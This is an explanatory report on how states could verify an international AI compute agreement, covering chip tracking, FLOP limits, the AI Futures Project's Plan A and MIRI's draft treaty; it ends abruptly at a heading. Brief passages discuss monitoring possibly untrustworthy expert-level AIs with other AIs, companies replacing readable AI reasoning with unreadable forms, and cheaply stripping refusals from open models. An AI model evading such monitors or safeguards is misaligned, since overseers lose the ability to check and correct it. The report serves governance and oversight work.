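# Verifying limits on AI misuse and AI-driven research under an international compute agreement

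## What an agreement on AI compute would have to verify

An international compute agreement would be a deal between states to limit some kinds of advanced AI by controlling AI chips. It might cap the size of models that anyone may train, require safeguards on models that companies release, or forbid the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each state would want verification, the process by which it gains justified confidence that the others are complying. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these have no means of enforcement or verification.

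Whether states can verify a treaty often decides whether they sign it. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states held off from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had a way to verify it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States will probably want verification for advanced AI, as they did for chemical weapons, because they expect it to have great military value.

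The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, uses "verification" to mean checking claims about how a developer trained a model, which safety tests and mitigations it applied, how the model scored, what people use it for, and how much computing power it relies on. The brief says this checking must not expose the developer's secrets or weaken the system's security. It also says that many properties of a model are hard to check directly, even for the people who built it, because methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove much to an outsider. This is one reason so many proposals start with the hardware.

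### Training, inference and how to count computing

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is computing that creates or changes the weights. It includes the long first stage, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and other data, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. A workload is whatever a set of chips is computing at a given time.

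A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP that went into it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An Nvidia H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). If engineers raise utilisation to 50%, the same chips do a quarter more work in the same time, and an inspector who only counted chips would not detect the increase.

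States own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with three times the computing power of an H100 as three. The unit is convenient but crude, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what a cluster can do.

### Why chips are the usual point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. But data and algorithms are very easy to copy, and a state that promises to delete a file has no good way to show that it kept no duplicate. A chip is a physical object in one place, so an inspector can count it and a supplier can refuse to ship it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that frontier training needs enormous amounts of computing, that the chips are usually concentrated in large data centres, and that few companies have enough of them. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan,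 makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A regime could therefore achieve a lot with the cooperation of a few firms and governments.

Some of this advantage may disappear. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly do what now takes a single very large one. A government that meant to break a treaty would have a strong incentive to do this. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding hidden buildings. Harack and colleagues go further, assuming for planning purposes that spreading out loses almost no efficiency, so the rules would cover small data centres too.

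Better algorithms are the other problem, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capable models over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligent AI, therefore treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work.

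### Four questions for a verifier

A regime built on chips has to answer the following:

1. Where are the chips?
2. Are they training a forbidden model?
3. Do deployed models run with the agreed safeguards against misuse?
4. Is anyone using AI for forbidden AI research?

Locating chips is much like taking inventory. A state lists its data centres, and foreign inspectors count the chips inside and install cameras to detect any removals. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. The hard part is finding chips that nobody has listed.

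Checking for forbidden training takes more work, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. But a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and those chips must exchange data at a high rate. An inspector can therefore track chip time and check whether the unaccounted time is enough for a violation. Suppose a state owns a million H100-equivalents and can show what they were doing for 99% of the time. The missing 1% equals 10,000 chips running continuously, the same fleet as in the example above, which could perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the treaty's limit is below that figure, accounting for 99% of chip time is not enough.

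Misuse takes far less compute than training. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards that stop a deployed model from helping with serious harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, or restricting who has access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Counting operations reveals nothing about these safeguards. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one). A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, whether it explains how to make a vaccine or a nerve agent. One H100 at peak speed could do this in a fifth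 of a second. The training run above took about 170 billion times as many operations.

A treaty also can't just ban models that are able to do harm, since most useful models are. Amodei expects the same systems to be among the best tools for defending against malicious AI. The verifier therefore has to check how every copy of a model is set up and what it does with requests. Scher and Thiergart call inference difficult to monitor because someone must first know everywhere it happens. A safeguard may also be cheap to remove. Harack and colleagues estimate that, once a large model's weights are public, a few thousand dollars and consumer hardware are enough to make small changes to it and run it on a modest scale. Removing a model's refusals may well be a change of that size, which would take far less compute than any FLOP limit a government would want to police.

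A limit on AI research would restrict the purpose for which a model is used. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic announced an experimental limit of this kind on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic. A rival government would have difficulty checking such a rule from outside, because a model that repairs a data-processing program may be helping a bank or helping to prepare the next training run. The chips and the model are identical in both cases, and the FLOP count and much of the code may be too.

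Reviewers can probably agree on some weapons instructions that no member of the public should get. AI research is harder to define because it overlaps with ordinary software engineering and statistics, and with work on making AI safer, which most treaties would presumably allow.

Instruments attached to the outside of the hardware do not solve this problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could add to existing chips and read remotely, but notes that they cannot verify what happens inside the computation. These instruments might well reveal that a site is training a large model, but they would reveal almost nothing about what a user asked for or why.

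### Declarations, mistakes and secrets

Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or institution that assesses it the Verifier. In an agreement between rivals, each side usually has both roles. They assume that the Prover wants the other side's trust but also looks for ways around the rules, and will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

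Such a Prover can give convincing evidence about what it has declared by letting inspectors into its declared sites, which are data centres registered under the agreement (Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a US-China agreement, calls them whitesites). Even an honest government would find it much harder to show that it has no undeclared sites and that no team somewhere is doing forbidden work. Counting chips helps a little because their number is finite. If the Verifier knows how many chips the factories have produced, it can subtract those in declared sites to work out how many could be in secret ones. This estimate will be too low if a state makes chips in secret, though Harack and colleagues observe that money and engineers committed to known production are not available for hidden production.

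The Verifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Some misses are tolerable. US Secretary of State George Shultz, testifying in 1988 on the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, conceded that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", and defended the treaty anyway. Verification should be good enough that a violation large enough to be worth committing would probably be discovered, and how hard this is again differs among the four questions. Suppose a cheat cuts a large training run into a thousand small jobs, and the Verifier examines a random 1% of all jobs. The chance that none of the thousand is examined is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Harack and colleagues therefore think that random checks would be enough to catch a major attempt of this kind, provided that an examiner can recognise a piece of the run. The same 1% sample would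 miss a single harmful answer 99 times out of 100. AI research is an intermediate case. A project that speeds up progress noticeably would involve many requests, so the sample would contain some of them, but the examiner would then have to decide what they were for.

When violations are rare, even an accurate test can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose inspectors screen 100,000 workloads, of which ten are violations, with a test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful work. The test flags nine violations and about 1,000 lawful workloads, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. If the Verifier treats every flag as cheating, the agreement will not last long, because states keep such agreements only while they believe the other side's punishments are responses to actual violations. If the Verifier investigates every flag, it has to ask the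 Prover for a closer look about 1,000 times.

Provers resist closer inspection. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because a rival can exploit the same information that would prove compliance. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in part because he feared they would expose the apparatus that kept him in power. With AI, a military that depends on the chips may be unwilling to reveal even where they are, and an inspector who checks a training run may learn the methods behind it. Checks on safeguards or research use could be more intrusive still, exposing what people ask the models, and some of those people will work for intelligence agencies. The Biological Weapons Convention ran into a similar obstacle. Offensive and defensive biology are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have had to gather information across the civilian biotechnology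 industry, including trade secrets.

One possible solution is a check that reveals only whether a party is complying. Some recent chips already support a first step towards this, called confidential computing. Two parties agree on a program, each supplies data that the other cannot see (a model from one side, say, and a set of test questions from the other), and both learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this would withstand every attack a state could mount. It also found that experts disagree widely about hardware built for the purpose, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues are among the more optimistic. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

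## Plan A: a US-China agreement built on inspected data centres

Plan A is probably the most detailed design for such an agreement. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, wrote it as a story about the years to 2040, titled *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and nobody builds it until 2040. According to the group's announcement of the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

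The story is a recommendation, so its writers had the American government make good choices. They then tried to predict how China, the companies and everyone else would react.

### Who joins and where the chips go

The agreement begins with the United States and China. Other countries with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain join later, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors. Each government regulates its own companies and can check what the other governments are doing, with no world regulator.

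The later members have little say. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan but speaks only for himself, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth AI produces.

Kokotajlo expects the two main parties to cooperate continuously rather than just sign one treaty. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side calling one another about the details. In the interview excerpt that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) reproduce, he compares the arrangement to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when the two staffs planned together constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project.

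Alexander thinks new chips are easier to control than existing ones because the few companies that design or make chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to make sure they do. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

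The governments then move the chips into declared sites, and each side's auditors can inspect the other side's sites. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) lists the accompanying rules. Factories, buyers and data centres must register and accept inspections, buyers need permission to resell chips, and a data centre must show that it can withstand a serious cyberattack.

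### What inspectors see

Plan A, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, separates the data centres that run models from those that develop them. An inference data centre may run only models on an approved list. Customers can send any request, but only verified model outputs may leave. This is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out the models' weights.

An R&D data centre may also train models and run experiments. It is a campus where several companies own and operate their own data centres. American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to make sure each company logs its activities.

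The logs go into two internal databases. One holds the model's weights, some of the training data and settings, and the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. No human may look at it, including company employees and foreign auditors. The other holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that AIs write out as they work. Researchers on the campus can read this one directly, and people outside can request pieces of it. Whatever leaves the campus also goes into a public record. A Chinese auditor at an American site could therefore learn how a company trains its model without getting a copy of the model.

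To protect the weights further, the plan caps the data leaving the R&D data centres at about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, and auctions off the right to use this channel. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, so a thief with the whole channel could send it out in 12 days. Alexander says that stealing a model's weights over such a connection would take decades, which seems too optimistic unless models become much larger or the thief gets only a small share of the channel. The cap probably helps mainly because everything sent through the channel becomes public, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as other data for all 12 days.

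### How either government could stop the chips

Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time. Alexander concedes that this software might not be ready when the deal begins. Until it is, the chips would have cruder kill switches, or the governments would arrange some other easy way to stop them.

The AI Futures Project also wants each side to be able to destroy any compute the other builds after the deal, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly where they started. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or each might build its new data centres in a third country. In Kokotajlo's example, the Americans build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. Either government could then destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone and, he hopes,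 without starting World War III.

### From a halt to a rising ceiling

When the two governments make their deal, neither has equipment that can show what the other's chips are computing. They therefore begin by halting all large-scale AI research and development for about six months of 2029, a rule they can check without that equipment. The transparency plan describes how governments could enforce a halt like this by declaring their compute and admitting inspectors to data centres, without giving anyone digital access to the clusters.

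This works better for some chips than for others. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip is switched off. But customers still want to use existing models, and a chip that is supposed to be serving them could be training a new model instead. Engineers could largely prevent this by altering chips so that they can only do inference. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), by a member of the team, lists the capacity to make such retrofits as something still to be built.

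The next stage depends on the devices in the project's Verification Plan, which would monitor the workloads at each declared site and report to both sides. Auditors would check that the devices were in place and that nobody had tampered with them. Alexander estimates that engineers need one to two years to get the devices ready. The initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

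Because one to two years is longer than six months, the scenario's dates work only if engineers start early or the governments allow some research to resume while their monitoring is still poor. Kokotajlo is asking people who understand hardware to start work on the devices now, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing them.

Once the governments can check workloads, they can replace a total ban on training with a limit on capabilities. In the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models within this limit in monitored data centres. The United States and China raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, and customers anywhere in the world can use the models.

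In the mid-2030s the parties pause AI capabilities at the level of the best human experts. They expect to be able to control such AIs, even if some are untrustworthy, by keeping them in secure data centres where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Large numbers of the expert-level AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably pursue what people want. The parties move on to superintelligence around 2040 because by then they think they have solved alignment. If they didn't think so, they could continue the pause indefinitely.

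By this time inspectors must visit much more than data centres. AI-driven industry grows so quickly that each side fears the other will outgrow it, or that someone will use the new technology to make a weapon. The parties therefore confine this growth to special economic zones that they all monitor.

### What the plan assumes, and why it has a deadline

Plan A assumes that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that a series of alarming events will persuade the American government to act. It also assumes that China will agree. Alexander argues that China shares the American worries about losing control of AI and is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Kokotajlo has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress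 and would slow if American progress did.

The plan depends on large quantities of specialised chips remaining necessary to train frontier models. Alexander reports the project's estimate that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one such model, which nobody could do in secret. If the output of consumer devices grew to around twice today's level, the project would want governments to cap it or manufacturers to redesign the devices' chips so that they couldn't train AI.

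The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan in place, though he considers every alternative worse.

They also expect the deal to weaken over time. One reason is political. Alexander points to the two START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Another reason is that a government might use its hidden chips to build dangerous AI. The project calculates that a covert effort with 1.5% of today's chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the parties should be finished before then.

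Progress in chips and algorithms may be the most serious reason. If a university's computers could train a dangerous model, a government would only need to hide a few machines, and counting chips would no longer give much assurance. The parties can slow this progress somewhat without much sacrifice. Stopping it would require either controls that risk authoritarianism or holding back the whole economy. The plan is to avoid both by getting what is needed from the agreement within a decade or two.

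### Why compute may grow and research must be public

This deadline helps explain why, under Plan A, the parties allow the world's stock of AI chips to grow very fast but restrict the discovery of better algorithms.

Suppose that declared sites hold 98.5% of the chips and a covert project holds the other 1.5%. The covert project gains nothing if the declared sites double their chips, but if a company finds an algorithm that halves the computing needed for a given result, and the covert project learns of it, that project can do twice as much with the chips it already has. An algorithm ten times as efficient would let the hidden 1.5% do what 15% of the world's chips could do before. Governments can also switch off or destroy surplus chips, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once it has spread.

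Some improvements are harder to copy than others. A new model architecture may fit in a short paper, but a huge library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning doesn't, and neither does software that engineers have tuned to a particular kind of chip. Plan A proposes that regulators steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy.

One might expect them to keep the research secret as well. They recommend the opposite, a rule they call total research transparency, under which almost all algorithms, code and experiments become public at once. The transparency plan compares it with three stricter options:

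| Option | Who sees the research | New training runs | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others get redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | People on site, who may not leave or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
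| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No | No new algorithms to leak |

The project calls these percentages very rough and says its members are not security experts. If the estimates are even roughly right, secrecy achieves little unless it is extreme. Under filtered transparency, almost half of the progress would still leak because researchers would leave with ideas in their heads. To reduce leakage to 14%, governments would have to keep the researchers and auditors inside and cut off their outside contact, and outsiders would have to trust their decisions.

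The project worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Regulators have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new methods to forbid. If the research were secret, the only experts who understood the latest results would work for the regulated companies. If it were public, academics and competitors could find the mistakes. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes this scrutiny as the main way the regime would settle its rules.

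Publication also makes cheating riskier. To hide an illegal training run in its logs, a company would have to guess what analyses thousands of strangers might try, which is harder than fooling a few overworked auditors. Companies would also have less reason to race. Many researchers think it helps safety that current AIs reason in readable text, but each company has an incentive to try replacing this with something faster and unreadable before a competitor does. Under total transparency, a company would see any competitor's attempt immediately and would have to share the results of its own.

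The project acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. The leading companies and much of the American executive branch would probably dislike giving the companies' methods to rivals. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms that would attract Beijing, namely access and time to catch up.

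### Who decides what is allowed

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but includes almost nothing about how they would agree on which uses to permit.

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while people are using it and could be enormously valuable to the economy. But regulators approve models by studying them before release, which doesn't work if a model keeps changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. More generally, governments ban whatever a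 majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

International agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Under Plan A, a government that lost the argument could protest, or it could cripple its rival's economy and have its own crippled in return, but it would have few options in between.

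One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He argued that public research and the threat of compute destruction would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise case by case. He offered to adopt any better procedure anyone proposed.

This is a fair answer to whether Plan A is better than nothing, but it doesn't do much to show that the two governments would sign, or that the arrangement would be stable if they did. The critic responded that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas detecting a dangerous AI project would depend on a panel of experts who may well disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, for instance because its economy depended on them less than the other's did. Kokotajlo's hundreds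 of officials in constant contact would help settle small disputes. But the wartime allies he has in mind were fighting an enemy that both could see, while in the 2031 dispute the two sides disagree about whether there is any danger.

### What happens to the extra chips if the deal fails

If the parties let compute grow for years and the agreement then collapses, they will have far more chips to race with than when it began. Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI could speed up its own development, has objected that they could redirect this compute very quickly. Kokotajlo accepts the problem, and thinks a resumed race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as one that had never stopped. With a hundred times as many chips, a training run that once took 100 days would take at least a day, and longer in practice because the work wouldn't divide perfectly.

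The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deter cheating. This should work if the switches are reliable and each government believes the other would use them. I expect the second condition to be harder to meet, because by the 2030s much of each economy would run on these chips, and a government that suspected cheating would have only days or weeks to decide whether to give them up. Putting data centres abroad makes them easier to attack, but the decision would be just as hard. Chips altered so that they can run models but not train them would give both sides more time, provided nobody could quickly reverse the alteration.

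### A much more efficient algorithm

Public research makes a different failure more likely, in which somebody discovers a method that needs only a small fraction of today's compute and everyone, including any covert project, learns of it at the same time. Plan A concedes that nobody could undo such a discovery.

Plan A argues in part that a covert project would still be short of chips. It also aims to prevent dangerous discoveries. Regulators would ban risky lines of research, and companies would have less to gain from looking for such discoveries because they have to share what they find. The 2031 dispute shows the limits of this approach. By the time the two presidents ban continual learning, companies and nonprofits all over the world have already read the preliminary results. The ban can stop declared sites from developing the idea, but a covert project already has the outline and may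 need only to fill in the details.

How much Plan A loses by giving up secrecy depends on whether the next big improvement requires large experiments. If it does, governments can see the experiments coming, and a covert project would struggle to finish the work. If a small laboratory could find and test the improvement on a few hundred chips, secrecy might have delayed its spread for a while, though the project's own figures suggest that ordinary secrecy would not have delayed it much.

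### Chip rules and surveillance

Many readers complained that Plan A would create a surveillance state. Alexander answers that the United States already regulates some medicines in much the same way. Factories that make Xanax or Adderall and the pharmacies that buy from them register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors find this very annoying, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14, and most people never notice the rules.

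He expects a similar result for chips. The industry's regulatory burden would go from about average for an American industry to around the 95th percentile, and prices might rise by a few percent. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and anything much cheaper almost certainly doesn't contain one.

Alexander does count it as a real loss of freedom that, after 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The plan would instead require companies to publish their algorithms, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish their algorithms.

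The comparison with medicines is convincing for rules on who may own chips, but weaker for monitoring what passes through them. A pharmacy database records that somebody bought Xanax, whereas a device that copies a data centre's traffic might record everything that person asked an AI about it. The critique of the deal focuses on this danger, since almost the whole economy is expected to run on AI. The plan allows some services to keep no record of what users ask, but caps them at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Services with partial privacy guarantees may use up to 100 million, and those with none up to 100 billion. If all three tiers reached their caps, the fully private one would have about a millionth of the total compute.

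The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would know less about what they did. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with a much larger private tier. If so, the parties could change those two features most easily. Alexander points out that companies already read some conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company decided against it. But OpenAI can at least refuse a government's request and make the government go to court. It would lose some of that protection once officials had their own equipment inside the data centre.

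## The MIRI draft treaty: a limit on training compute and a ban on some research

Plan A lets companies keep training models and makes them publish what they learn. MIRI's Technical Governance Team would stop large training runs and much of the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the team's full draft treaty and a commentary on each article. The team wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models.

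The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules. The drafters hope nearly every other state will join. They describe the numbers in the text as best guesses.

### The limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on its total FLOP:

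| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training of more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

Post-training is any training after a model's first long training stage. For models older than the treaty, all further training counts as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them, so no government could recall those weights. The lower limit would let people make small changes to these models but not large ones.

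The main limit on training compute is deliberately set below the amount used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a compute limit at which they expect models to be harmless, with some margin for better algorithms.

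In the monitored band, a developer must submit all its code and data before training starts. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, must both approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

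### How small a cluster matters

To enforce a FLOP limit, inspectors need to watch every group of chips that could reach it within a practical time. The time a group needs, in seconds, is the limit divided by the number of operations it performs each second.

An H100 with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, so 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds. That is about 29 days on a thousand H100s, or about five years on sixteen.

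The drafters themselves estimate that 16 chips would take two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. Switching to 8-bit lets a developer finish a run sooner but doesn't reduce the FLOP counted under the treaty.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (8-bit, 50% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|
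| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 79 years | 32 years |

If inspectors monitored only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, someone with slightly fewer could train a forbidden model in about a month. The draft therefore requires states to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and house it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register. A lower threshold would give more security, but smaller clusters are harder to find, and the drafters already expect difficulty with those below 100 chips.

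States would have 120 days to locate and consolidate these clusters. This seems optimistic, because an appendix to the draft allows two years to finish finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Under the draft's assumptions, a cluster near the top of that range could complete a forbidden training run in about four months.

The post-training limit is also harder to enforce than the main one. It is ten times lower, so 16 H100s could reach it in six months, or in 73 days under the draft treaty's assumptions. Their owner wouldn't have to register them, so governments would be relying mainly on people to obey the law.

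### Why the draft bans research

If governments limited only compute, models would still improve through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If 16 chips is the right registration threshold today, it would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and during the third year even a single chip would be too many. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of this yearly factor from 3 to 60. At 60, a single chip would be too many within the first year.

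Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the FLOP limits would hardly constrain it.

Slowing research down may therefore not be enough for a treaty meant to last decades. If a ban cut efficiency gains from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the registration line would fall from 16 chips to one in about seven years. For that fall to take about 30 years, efficiency could improve by only around 10% a year. The safety margin in the original limit would add some time, but nobody knows how large that margin is.

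The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs;
- ways of training AI across scattered sites outside monitoring, or of evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each line of restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it. Nobody could carry out banned research, and states could not fund, teach, publish or host it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

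The boundary between banned and permitted research will sometimes be hard to draw. A team that finds a faster way to train a medical model may also have found a faster way to train a chatbot, and might not know it. The draft would have governments set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but a researcher would have to recognise the discovery and be willing to give it up.

### Whether governments may ban research

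In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) argues that a ban on some research is less strange than it sounds. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone thinks of it. The United States also used export controls to restrict the spread of cryptography until the 1990s.

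Neither example settles whether an AI research ban would survive the US Constitution's protection of speech, and Scher regards the law as still ambiguous. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. A challenge to the cryptography rules reached an appeals court and also ended without a strongly binding precedent.

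Governments can discourage research without forbidding it. In 2014 the United States stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Biologists meeting at Asilomar in 1975 agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The MIRI team suggests starting with funding and publication, since most researchers want legal, paid work.

The nuclear precedent is a weaker guide to enforcing research restrictions than to making them law. A bomb designer still needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, but someone who knows a much better training algorithm may need only a modest number of ordinary chips.

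### How inspectors would check the ban

Because a researcher can develop an algorithm without using much compute, the draft relies largely on watching people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. They would also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

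Interviewing researchers is practical only if few people need to be interviewed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. If 50 interviewers each saw two people a day, they would need ten weeks to interview all the company staff and nearly three years to interview all the conference attendees.

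Inspectors would also get some evidence of restricted research from monitored training runs. If a developer's code contained a technique missing from the approved list, somebody had probably been doing such research. A covert team could avoid leaving this evidence by never using its discoveries at a declared site.

Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Even a state that was complying might keep foreign inspectors out of its classified research, and it would then find it hard to reassure its rivals.

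Small teams are the hardest to monitor. The drafters acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware could explore an alternative approach to AI, and that foreign intelligence services might not notice. In his talk, Scher calls the checks on research a "kitchen sink approach" and says he isn't sure they would work.

A government that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. Approval requires consensus, so as long as the council consists of the United States and China, either can block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, sanctions and, as a last resort, the cyberattacks or military strikes that the draft also permits.

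### What people could still do with AI

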